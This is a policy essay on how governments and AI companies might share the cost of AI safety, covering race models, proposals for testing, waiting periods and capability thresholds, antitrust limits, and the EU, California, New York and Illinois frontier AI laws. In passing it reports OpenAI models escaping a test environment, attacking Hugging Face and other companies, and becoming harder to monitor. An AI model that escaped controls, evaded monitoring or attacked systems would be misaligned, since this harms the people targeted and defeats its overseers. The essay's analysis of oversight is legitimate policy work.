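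In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. The history of the Responsible Scaling Policy supports his point about revision. But two months after he wrote, Anthropic announced the postponement of the training run, which gave its rivals at least six weeks to catch up. That makes it harder to maintain that the proposals all benefit the company.

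Karpf's strongest objection concerns the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator at an AI company has no such power. An evaluator paid a competitive salary by the company isn't independent, and one who earns a fifth of what the staff do will eventually apply for a job there. He expects the relationship to resemble Arthur Andersen's with Enron, the energy company it audited before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal.

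The early results are more encouraging. METR and Redwood Research had no legal powers but still found real flaws in OpenAI's systems. However, evaluators have had less access than Anthropic and OpenAI promised. According to thezvi, protecting trade secrets makes full access troublesome and expensive, even for a company with nothing else to hide.

Compulsory disclosure doesn't by itself solve the problem. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for California's law alongside its own policy. He expects a less willing company could satisfy a reporting requirement without revealing much.

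### Agreeing with rivals to slow down

When Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September, the former Trump official David Sacks dared them to start without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, people would know that their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour) or an election stunt (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Both companies later paused some of their work, which partly answers his challenge. But Sacks was asking each company to bear the whole burden of slowing down for only part of the benefit. In Gan's model, a developer that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of what a common rule does.

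OpenAI made the same complaint from experience in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. In it, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared safety standards so that a company that takes more care isn't at a disadvantage. They said the September pause had hurt OpenAI's competitive position and that OpenAI doesn't know what standards its rivals apply. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had already proposed common measurements and incident-reporting procedures, which would make it easier to learn what rivals do.

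A company that has just borne a cost has an interest in seeing its rivals bear it too. That doesn't make the argument for common standards wrong, since they are meant to make every company bear the cost. It matters more whether the standards would cover the costly measures or only the ones the leading companies already take.

Rivals could try to agree on such standards themselves, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of the justification. They judge many others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Gan cites Department of Justice guidance that applies this more lenient test to qualifying research ventures and to work on technical standards.

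A shared test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon fits fairly easily under that heading. An agreement to train the next model more slowly is more doubtful, because customers would have to wait longer for a better product. Gan's model gives some support for treating it differently from an agreement on prices or output, because developers that used less computing power for research would have more left to serve customers with their existing models. But Gan's model includes neither prices nor demand, so it can't show whether customers would gain overall, and Gan doesn't claim that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless.

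The White House Accord does not limit how fast its signatories develop AI, but they are to meet regularly to agree on safety standards and best practices. Gan cites a warning from Crowell & Moring that this could raise antitrust concerns.

Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before it works on safety. Amodei thinks some kinds of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support. Both can be right. A company may pause, hire evaluators or copy a rival's safeguards on its own, because antitrust law's restrictions on agreements don't apply when there is no agreement. The law is less clear when one company slows down on condition that another does the same, as Hassabis and Amodei have both suggested they would like to do.

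Permission to agree on a slowdown wouldn't be enough to make the agreement last. If every company slowed down equally, each would keep its relative position, but any of them could gain an advantage by secretly speeding up. So they would have to monitor one another closely, which means sharing the kind of information about future products that competition authorities prefer rivals to keep private. If a government set the pace instead and sent its own inspectors, the companies would be obeying a law and wouldn't need to make a deal or show each other their plans.

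## Choosing a rule that binds every developer

A government that wants every frontier developer to accept the alignment tax can test models and block unsafe ones, make developers pay for the harm they cause, subsidise safety work, change the price of computing power, or limit how fast anyone may advance. These options impose different parts of the tax on developers, and some can make AI less safe if the government misjudges the situation.

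| Instrument | What developers give up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing, with power to block release | Money and time for the tests, plus performance if a model needs stronger safeguards to pass | Achieves little if the pass mark is low |
| Liability for harm | Whatever safety work costs less than the damages it avoids | A company can't pay for a disaster larger than its own worth |
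| Subsidies for safety work | Less money than before, because taxpayers cover part of the development tax | Doesn't make up for delay or lost performance |
| Dearer computing power | Money, on safety and capability work alike | Can reduce safety |
| Speed limits | Time | Companies may not spend the time on safety |

### Testing, liability and speed limits

Leading companies already test their models before release and let outsiders test them too, as thezvi points out, so a legal duty to test would change little by itself. It would matter only if a model could fail the tests and failing them stopped its release.

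Under liability, developers choose their own safety measures and pay damages if those measures fall short. One advantage is that a developer usually knows more about its model than a regulator does. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposes relying on the common law, which already applies to AI in American courts, and adding only a duty for large developers to disclose how they evaluate and reduce risks. The proposal would not limit development itself.

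Liability can't make a company lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can expect to lose only $10 billion. It would therefore refuse to spend $20 billion on removing the risk, even though that would prevent $100 billion of expected damage. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, so that a company that obeyed the rules but failed to take reasonable care would still have to pay.

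Speed limits act on calendar time. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that companies set speed limits for themselves, with an exception if keeping to the limit would put them behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. A law that also bound the competitor would make that exception unnecessary. It couldn't guarantee that anyone used the time well, though. Amodei accepts that slowing down is worthwhile only if companies use the time to strengthen their safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

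### Computing prices and subsidies

Developers need computing power for both capability and safety work, so a government might try to influence them through its price. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race in which each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s):

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

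Here p is the system's performance and s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. Odds of 4 to 1, for example, mean an 80 percent chance. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly results improve with extra computing power.

The safety elasticity of performance, θ, measures how steeply safety trades off against performance. If performance rises by 1 percent and the computing power spent on safety stays the same, the odds of avoiding disaster fall by about θ percent. The safety tax is large when θ is high, but θ can also be zero or negative, as it might be for self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were safe.

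Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and computing power becomes so cheap that a developer doubles what it spends on each kind of work. The odds of avoiding disaster then change by a factor of

2^(α − θβ)

If θ is 0.5, this is 1.19, so odds of 4 to 1 improve to 4.8 to 1. If θ is 1.5, it is 0.84, and the odds worsen to 3.4 to 1. Developers wouldn't necessarily double both, but when Jensen and colleagues solve the full model for identical developers, they find the same dividing line. Dearer computing power makes disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. (Their introduction states this condition the other way round, but their derivation and abstract support this version.)

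A tax on computing power would therefore help if the trade-off is steep and do harm if it is shallow. The evidence is mixed. Bai and colleagues found that larger models lost less performance when trained to be harmless, which suggests a low θ for that kind of safety. But GPT-6 Astra is more capable than its predecessor and harder to monitor, which suggests a higher θ for oversight.

Who gets a subsidy also matters. In the model, a developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. If one developer's performance is four times the other's, its chance is 80 percent, and a 1 percent improvement by either developer raises its own chance by 0.16 percentage points. If their performance is equal, the same improvement adds 0.25 points. A subsidy that helps the weaker developer catch up therefore gives both more reason to put computing power into performance. When θ is high, that extra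 performance makes a disaster considerably more likely.

Jensen and colleagues tested this with one developer twice as productive as the other and a subsidy that halved the price of computing power. With a moderately steep trade-off, the safest choice was to subsidise only the stronger developer, because a longer lead reduced the pressure on it. With a very steep trade-off, subsidising neither was safest. If the trade-off is shallow and either developer can cause a disaster, it is better to help the weaker developer than the stronger one, because a developer that falls far behind starts to cut corners.

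Subsidising the most careful developer can also backfire. If one developer fears a disaster more than its rival does, a subsidy may lead the rival to cut corners on safety to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to compensate. The policy works more reliably when the rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. A large enough subsidy to any one developer also makes disaster very unlikely, because nobody else can compete. But that amounts to creating a monopoly, and it fails if the favoured developer wants more performance for its own sake.

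These are numerical results for the cases Jensen and colleagues tried, not proofs. They also concern cheap computing power that a developer can use however it likes. Jensen and colleagues suggest future study of a discount given in return for a promised level of safety. This might avoid the problem, but the government would have to check how developers used the computing power.

### When regulation helps and when it gets in the way

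*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models companies that race in pairs and tend to copy whatever strategy has done best. A careful company moves at speed 1, while a careless one moves at a higher speed, v, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains.

When the finish is near, the final prize is worth so much more than anything earned along the way that only the prize matters. Two careless companies reach it v times as fast as two careful ones and keep it with probability 1 − p. As a group, they would do better to be careful if v(1 − p) is less than 1, or

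p > 1 − 1/v

An individual company has more reason to be careless. Against a careful rival it wins the whole prize instead of half, and if it is careful against a careless rival it gets nothing. A company that is equally likely to meet either kind can expect a quarter of the prize if it is careful. If it is careless it can expect three-quarters, multiplied by v(1 − p). Care therefore spreads only if

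p > 1 − 1/(3v)

For a careless speed of 1.5, the two limits are 33 and 78 percent:

| Risk of a setback | Best for the companies as a group | What they do without a rule | Effect of requiring care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Carelessness | Carelessness | Blocks useful innovation |
| 33% to 78% | Care | Carelessness | Makes the companies better off |
| Above 78% | Care | Care | Changes nothing |

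The lower limit is far too high for a technology that endangers the public. Han and colleagues show that the limits stay the same if a setback also hurts the other companies in the race, but they don't count harm to anyone outside it. Suppose each setback also costs the public nine times the value of the prize. The companies and the public together then do better with care if 1.5 × (1 − p − 9p) is less than 1, meaning at any risk p above 3.3 percent. The companies would still be careless up to 78 percent, so a rule would be worthwhile over a much wider range of risks.

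The model also includes a simple inspector, who takes away a careless company's earnings from any round in which the company is caught. In a short race, this doesn't change either limit. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the inspector catches careless companies in half of all rounds, but each time they lose only earnings worth 4, while the prize is worth 100 for each round of the race. A fine won't change a developer's behaviour unless it is in proportion to what the developer hopes to win.

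In a long race, steady earnings matter more than the distant prize, and careful companies do better even at levels of risk where careless ones dominate a short race. Companies may then be too cautious, and a regulator could help by encouraging some risk-taking. In later work summarised by Jensen and colleagues, Han's group found that penalties for unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk, but only penalties can suppress innovation too much. This is a reason to prefer subsidies when the risk is modest or very uncertain. When a disaster could harm millions of people, too little regulation is worse than too much.

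### Which company the rule should bind

A hospital's AI system may come from a specialist company that has adapted a frontier developer's general model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how regulating the hospital system can make it less safe, even though that is where patients could come to harm.

In their simplest model, the developer first sets the technology's level of safety, and the specialist can then raise it. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes. If the two companies split revenue equally and no rule applies, each improves safety by 0.25, for a total of 0.5, and makes a profit of 0.1875.

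Now the government requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49. The developer can stop doing safety work, because it knows the specialist will have to do all of it. Safety falls to 0.49. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the specialist's almost disappears. By the same formulas, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum, so a weak rule could reduce safety by up to a quarter.

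Binding both companies avoids this. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third, to 0.25. The companies could have agreed to this without a law, but the specialist would have done better by breaking the agreement once the developer had finished its share. The rule makes the agreement credible, and Laufer and colleagues think this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

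Both companies gain only because customers in the model pay for safety, so they would be less keen on a rule against dangers that customers don't notice. Still, the warning about weak rules applies to any law that regulates the uses of AI but not the general AI models behind them. Such a law could let frontier developers pass the alignment tax to smaller companies that know less about those models.

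### Amodei's proposals for a law

In June 2025 Amodei asked the American government only for a disclosure standard. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* quotes his warning that blocking state laws without a federal plan would leave "no national policy as a backstop". A year later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that Claude Mythos Preview had proved the risks were real, so the government should regulate frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

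Under his June framework, a qualified third party would have to test any model above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model's release if the risk was unacceptable. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights and report safety incidents promptly.

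In November he set out five principles for a law, which would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives a detailed account:

- Companies assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release.
- A government agency or licensed third party tests the model, and regulators can block its training or internal use as well as its release.
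- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, on the model of bank supervision.
- A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to help build the next one. A qualified agency can extend the wait, and safety work is exempt.
- Regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The biggest change from June is the power over training and internal use. A rule that applies only at release comes too late for a model that escapes from its test environment, as OpenAI's did in July, or that is already building its successor. Such a rule also lets a company keep racing in secret, which breaks a joint slowdown in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

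Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days, though he has said it could grow over time. By METR's estimates, Anthropic could lose at most 5.6 days of progress in those 14 days. At the same rate, a wait of 60 to 90 days would set a developer back at most 24 to 36 days for each model. But if AI made research five times as fast, going without its help for that long would set the developer back 48 to 72 days. The same wait would therefore slow developers more as AI took over more of the work, which is when humans would most need time to study each new model.

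The waiting period would be hard to enforce. A company could release several small improvements, none of them "much more capable" than the last, or describe capability research as safety work. In his September essay, Amodei warned that limits on using AI to improve AI may be easier to get around than tests of a model's behaviour, according to NDTV Profit. Evaluators would have to see the company's internal work to catch this, so the waiting period depends on his third principle, which provides for them. A law requiring companies to admit evaluators, with penalties for obstruction, would also address much of Karpf's complaint that they lack the backing bank supervisors have.

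Some critics think even this is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban is the right response if nobody can build an aligned version of such a system, because the alignment tax is then total. Amodei believes developers can build AI safely, but if they failed to prove it, his thresholds could have the same effect as a ban.

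### OpenAI's capability thresholds

OpenAI published a plan on the same day as Amodei's five principles. The company wants developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and to raise those limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it has enough safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. The first threshold would focus on monitorability, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

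To measure capability, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the correct tokens probabilities q₁ to q_N, its perplexity is

exp[ −(ln q₁ + … + ln q_N)/N ]

Lower perplexity is better. A model has a perplexity of 10 if it gives every correct token a probability of one in ten, and 5 if it gives each a probability of one in five.

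Perplexity by itself is a poor basis for a legal threshold. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the measure is difficult to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could make a model far more capable through reinforcement learning and still stay below the threshold. OpenAI also calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

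A more basic gap is that OpenAI's plan depends on agreement between companies and gives governments no specific role. It doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Companies would be as tempted to break this agreement as any other voluntary promise. Still, the principle of proving safeguards before each threshold is sound, and it closely resembles Amodei's fifth principle. Putting it into law, with an independent agency choosing the tests, would add the enforcement OpenAI's plan lacks.

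Amodei's plan is the better starting point, because it puts the costs of testing and delay on every frontier company and doesn't depend on goodwill. But like OpenAI, he gives no values for the thresholds, which will determine how much of the alignment tax the law imposes on developers.

### Whether incumbents would write the rules

David Sacks called the companies' September appeal a bid for regulatory capture, an objection that applies to almost any rule with high fixed costs. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argues that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance and influence common standards more easily than new competitors can. If testing and audits cost $50 million a year, for example, they would take 0.1 percent of a company's revenue if it earns $50 billion, and half if it earns $100 million.

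The usual reply is to exempt small companies, as Amodei's five principles do. A start-up that wanted to train a frontier model would lose the exemption, but it would already be spending so much on computing power that another $50 million might not stop it. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that rules aimed only at the frontier let the companies already there write the rules and shut everyone else out.

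In Gan's model, more developers make the race more dangerous, and Jensen and colleagues find that bringing rivals level can do the same. A barrier to entry might therefore reduce the risk of disaster somewhat, though it would also mean less competition and more power for a few companies. Governments shouldn't create barriers to reduce that risk, but less competition doesn't necessarily make AI less safe.

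We can infer little about a company's motive from its support for a rule. It may want to burden smaller rivals, or it may want to take more care and need its rivals to do so too, as in Laufer and colleagues' model. Asking whom the rule would hurt is more useful. A waiting period would most hurt the company with the strongest new model, so a leader that supports one doesn't appear to be protecting itself. But a company that had fallen behind might welcome a law that slowed the leader. Anthropic's critics note that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, shortly before Anthropic announced its delay. The best protection against capture is to keep companies from designing their own tests, which is another reason not to adopt OpenAI's perplexity figures as they stand.

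### Mistakes and abuse by the regulator

Le Pogam also objects that the regulator would be a single point of failure. He says Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. This is unfair to the June framework, which limits the government's power to the four areas of risk and calls for protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In the same essay, Amodei proposes that anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them.

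The objection is stronger against the November version. The new testing areas include national security, which is vaguer than biological weapons and so easier for an administration to use against a company it dislikes. The power to stop training also gives the government much more control over a company's business than the power to stop a release. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei wants authorities to follow clear procedures when they block a model. A law would need to spell out those procedures, including published reasons and a quick appeal to a court.

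Honest regulators will make mistakes too. Suppose two models in every 100 are dangerous, and a test classifies 90 percent of both dangerous and safe models correctly. On average it will block 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones, so more than four-fifths of the blocked models will be safe. That would be intolerable if blocks were permanent, but if a block leads to a more thorough second test, most developers of the blocked safe models will lose a few weeks.

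Amodei warns that rules written too early can focus on the wrong things. He thinks 95 percent of the work of complying with a fixed list of requirements could easily go to items that turn out to matter very little, while serious risks are missing from the list. A company can revise its own policy when that happens, but a legislature may take years to change a law. It is probably better for the law to state its aims and let an agency update the tests, because AI changes too quickly for fixed ones. This gives the agency more of the discretion that worries Le Pogam, but courts can review its decisions.

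### Benefits that arrive later

Slower AI development also delays new medicines and other benefits, and some people will die waiting for a treatment that could have saved them. The Blaze notes that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of fake news and spam. That harm didn't materialise, and later systems proved useful in medicine and mathematics. The Blaze therefore argues that each new warning needs its own evidence.

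That is a fair demand, and a good reason to tie delays to test results. But the evidence in 2026 is much stronger than it was for GPT-2, because OpenAI's models hacked other companies. By Gan's figures, a three-month delay that binds every developer is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percent. Gan measures the cost of delay in developers' profits, and someone waiting for a cure would consider the delay more harmful than that.

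Governments can also recover some of the lost time by speeding up drug approval. Amodei writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe, and he suggests that regulators prepare now to accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments. A 90-day wait is about 3 percent of that time, although it would recur with each much more capable model.

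## Judging how far existing law goes

To make every developer accept the alignment tax, a law has to bind all the developers that matter, require safety work as well as paperwork, apply before a model is released, and cost more to break than to obey. The European Union and three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, but none of these laws meets all four conditions.

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can underlie many different products, and adds duties for the most capable ones, which it classifies as posing a systemic risk. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both take effect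 in January 2027, though the Illinois act's main duties start a year later.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Providers of the most capable models on the EU market | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California |
| Safety work | Evaluate models and reduce systemic risks | Follow a safety framework that the developer writes | Much as in California | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit |
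| Training and internal use | Only partly covered | Developer sends the state summaries of internal risks | Developer must file a statement before developing a model in the state | Developer sends the state summaries, normally every three months |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

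### Which developers the laws bind

The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws is ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three states use the same core template. In each, the heaviest duties fall on developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York first planned to define these large developers by computing power but switched to California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

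A company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A start-up that has raised $5 billion but has no product yet could train a frontier model. In Illinois it would have to publish a short report when it released the model and notify the state of serious incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or an audit. Amodei's June proposal would close this gap by also covering companies that spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

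In Europe, companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign. The Act still applies to Meta, but the Commission has to judge its safety work without an agreed standard.

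### Safety work or a description of it

The EU goes furthest in requiring actual safety work. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers providers must address, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

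But the Act sets no pass mark, and the Commission relies heavily on what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to check those declarations itself, including claims about computing power and test results.

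The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. If the answers aren't good enough, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. By late November it had gone back to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor, as OpenAI has said of GPT-6 Astra.

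The state laws let each developer decide how much safety work to do. In Illinois, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The law lists ten topics for the framework to cover but sets no minimum standard for any of them.

This still improves on a purely voluntary policy, because a developer that quietly breaks its own framework violates the law. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under this law, Anthropic could have dropped its promise to pause by publishing the change and explaining why. The law also gives developers a reason to promise little, since they could be fined for breaking any specific commitment they make.

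Only Illinois requires an independent audit, a duty that Latham & Watkins (2026) say has no equivalent in California or New York. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer or be paid according to the result, and must have access to unredacted documents. These rules partly address Karpf's worry about evaluators who depend on the company, although the company still chooses and pays the auditor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats the audit as a step from disclosure to verification. The auditor verifies whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and therefore with a framework the developer wrote itself, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

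### Training and internal use

None of these three laws lets a state stop a training run. Illinois's SB 315 does require large developers to assess risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. Developers must send the state a summary of these assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they propose. California has a similar rule, and its summaries are confidential because lawmakers removed the assessments from public disclosure, according to a California Legislature analysis. Illinois also keeps its summaries confidential.

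Confidential summaries protect sensitive information, but rivals learn nothing from them, so the summaries don't shorten the lag that can break a joint slowdown in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The rules on incidents leave a similar gap. Illinois requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An attack like the one OpenAI's models made on Hugging Face in July might therefore not qualify, unless the damage were catastrophic or a model had deceived its developer to escape controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it wouldn't count. California also narrowed its definition, limiting some categories to incidents that cause harm, according to the California State Assembly.

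New York's law is less strict than it first seems. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from even developing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But this is a filing requirement, and the penalty for ignoring it is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). The RAISE Act's best chance of becoming tougher is a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains.

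European law is less clear. The AI Act exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market, but providers must assess systemic risks that arise from development as well as from use. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. It is uncertain whether these powers would cover a developer that kept its best model inside the company for a year to help build the next one.

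### A fine against six weeks of revenue

Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year and can release its next model six weeks earlier by skipping safety work that the AI Act requires. The largest possible fine is 3 percent of turnover, or $1.5 billion. Six weeks of revenue is

50 × 6/52 = $5.8 billion

or nearly four times as much. Put another way, the maximum fine equals 11 days of revenue, the length of OpenAI's pause in September. The ratio is the same for any company with a turnover above €500 million, the point at which 3 percent overtakes the €15 million alternative.

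That comparison makes the fine look weaker than it is, because a company that delays a new model goes on selling its old ones. Let x be the share of sales it loses during the delay, m the share of those sales that would have been profit, and q the chance that the Commission catches it and imposes the full fine. Skipping the work then pays if

x × m × 6/52 > q × 0.03

If the delay costs the company a fifth of its sales, and half of that would have been profit, it loses about $0.58 billion. The expected fine is larger than this loss if the chance of paying it is above 38 percent. If the lost profit is more than 26 percent of what total sales would have been without the delay, the fine is smaller than the loss even if the company is sure to pay it.

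Growth weakens the fine further, because the limit depends on turnover in the previous financial year. If turnover was only $20 billion that year, the maximum fine is $0.6 billion, and the chance of a full fine would have to be about 96 percent to deter the company. The delay may also do lasting damage. A company that lost customers worth another 5 percent of its annual sales would give up $1.25 billion more in profit, bringing its total loss above the maximum fine of $1.5 billion.

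The calculation leaves out the Commission's strongest power, restricting a model's access to the European market. If a fifth of the company's sales are in the EU and half of that is profit, losing the whole market would cost $5 billion a year. Sixteen weeks of exclusion would cost about as much as the maximum fine. A ban on one model would cost less if customers accepted an older one instead. The calculation also omits lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation, and the cost of the safety work.

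It is uncertain whether the Commission would use these powers against a leading American company. Soares reports that after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, thinks the first three to six months of enforcement could shape how companies and regulators behave for years. If companies conclude that the Commission won't risk a trade dispute, q will be low and even a large fine will do little to deter them.

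The American fines are too small for any such calculation. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year earns $1 million in about ten minutes. Illinois would have to penalise it for about 190 repeat violations to match the $580 million the company would lose in the six-week delay. If an audit costs more than $3 million, even refusing one could be cheaper than complying, apart from the bad publicity. California and New York both cut their maximum penalties for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, but the original amounts would have made little difference to a company this large.

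As introduced in 2025, California's bill SB 813 would offer developers a reward instead of a penalty. It would let the state authorise private organisations to certify AI models, and a developer sued over injury or property damage could cite the certificate as a defence. Developers would seek certification only if they thought the protection was worth it, so the bill wouldn't bind a careless rival. It would also weaken liability for certified developers, which Amodei opposes.

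### Whether federal law should override the states

Congress had passed no frontier safety law by December 2026, and the White House had spent a year trying to stop states from passing their own. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In February 2026, the White House told a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

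In March the administration asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considered too burdensome. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) quotes the administration as saying that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". Under the proposal, states would keep general laws against fraud and those that protect children and consumers. The request did not repeal any state law. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no authority to repeal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

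Congress does have that authority. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July, would require frontier developers to publish risk plans, report incidents and submit to outside review. In return, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in those areas. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the office of Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, said it would make the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws federal.

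The bill's prospects changed when Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the new version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI that helps build new AI. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hadn't agreed to the changes, and the full text wasn't yet public at the end of November. Trump can also veto whatever the new Congress passes.

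The technology industry argues that companies need a single rule because they can't easily follow 50 different ones. Matt Schruers, who leads an industry trade group, made this case at a debate on 1 December, but the conflict he described was between age checks and limits on collecting personal data (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Frontier safety laws conflict much less. The three states share definitions and thresholds, and Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal law in place of its own.

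A federal minimum that states can exceed is the better choice for anyone worried about the alignment tax. A strict law in one large state binds every developer that wants to do business there, so it can raise the standard for all of them while Congress debates. A weak federal law would prevent this if it also set a maximum. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected at the same debate to a proposed three-year freeze on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

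### Which parts of the tax the laws make equal

Existing laws equalise part of the development tax. Every large frontier developer has to pay people to assess catastrophic risks, write a framework and report incidents. Illinois will also require an audit from 2028, and the EU requires evaluations and security measures. But two companies can both meet these duties even if one has a far larger safety team.

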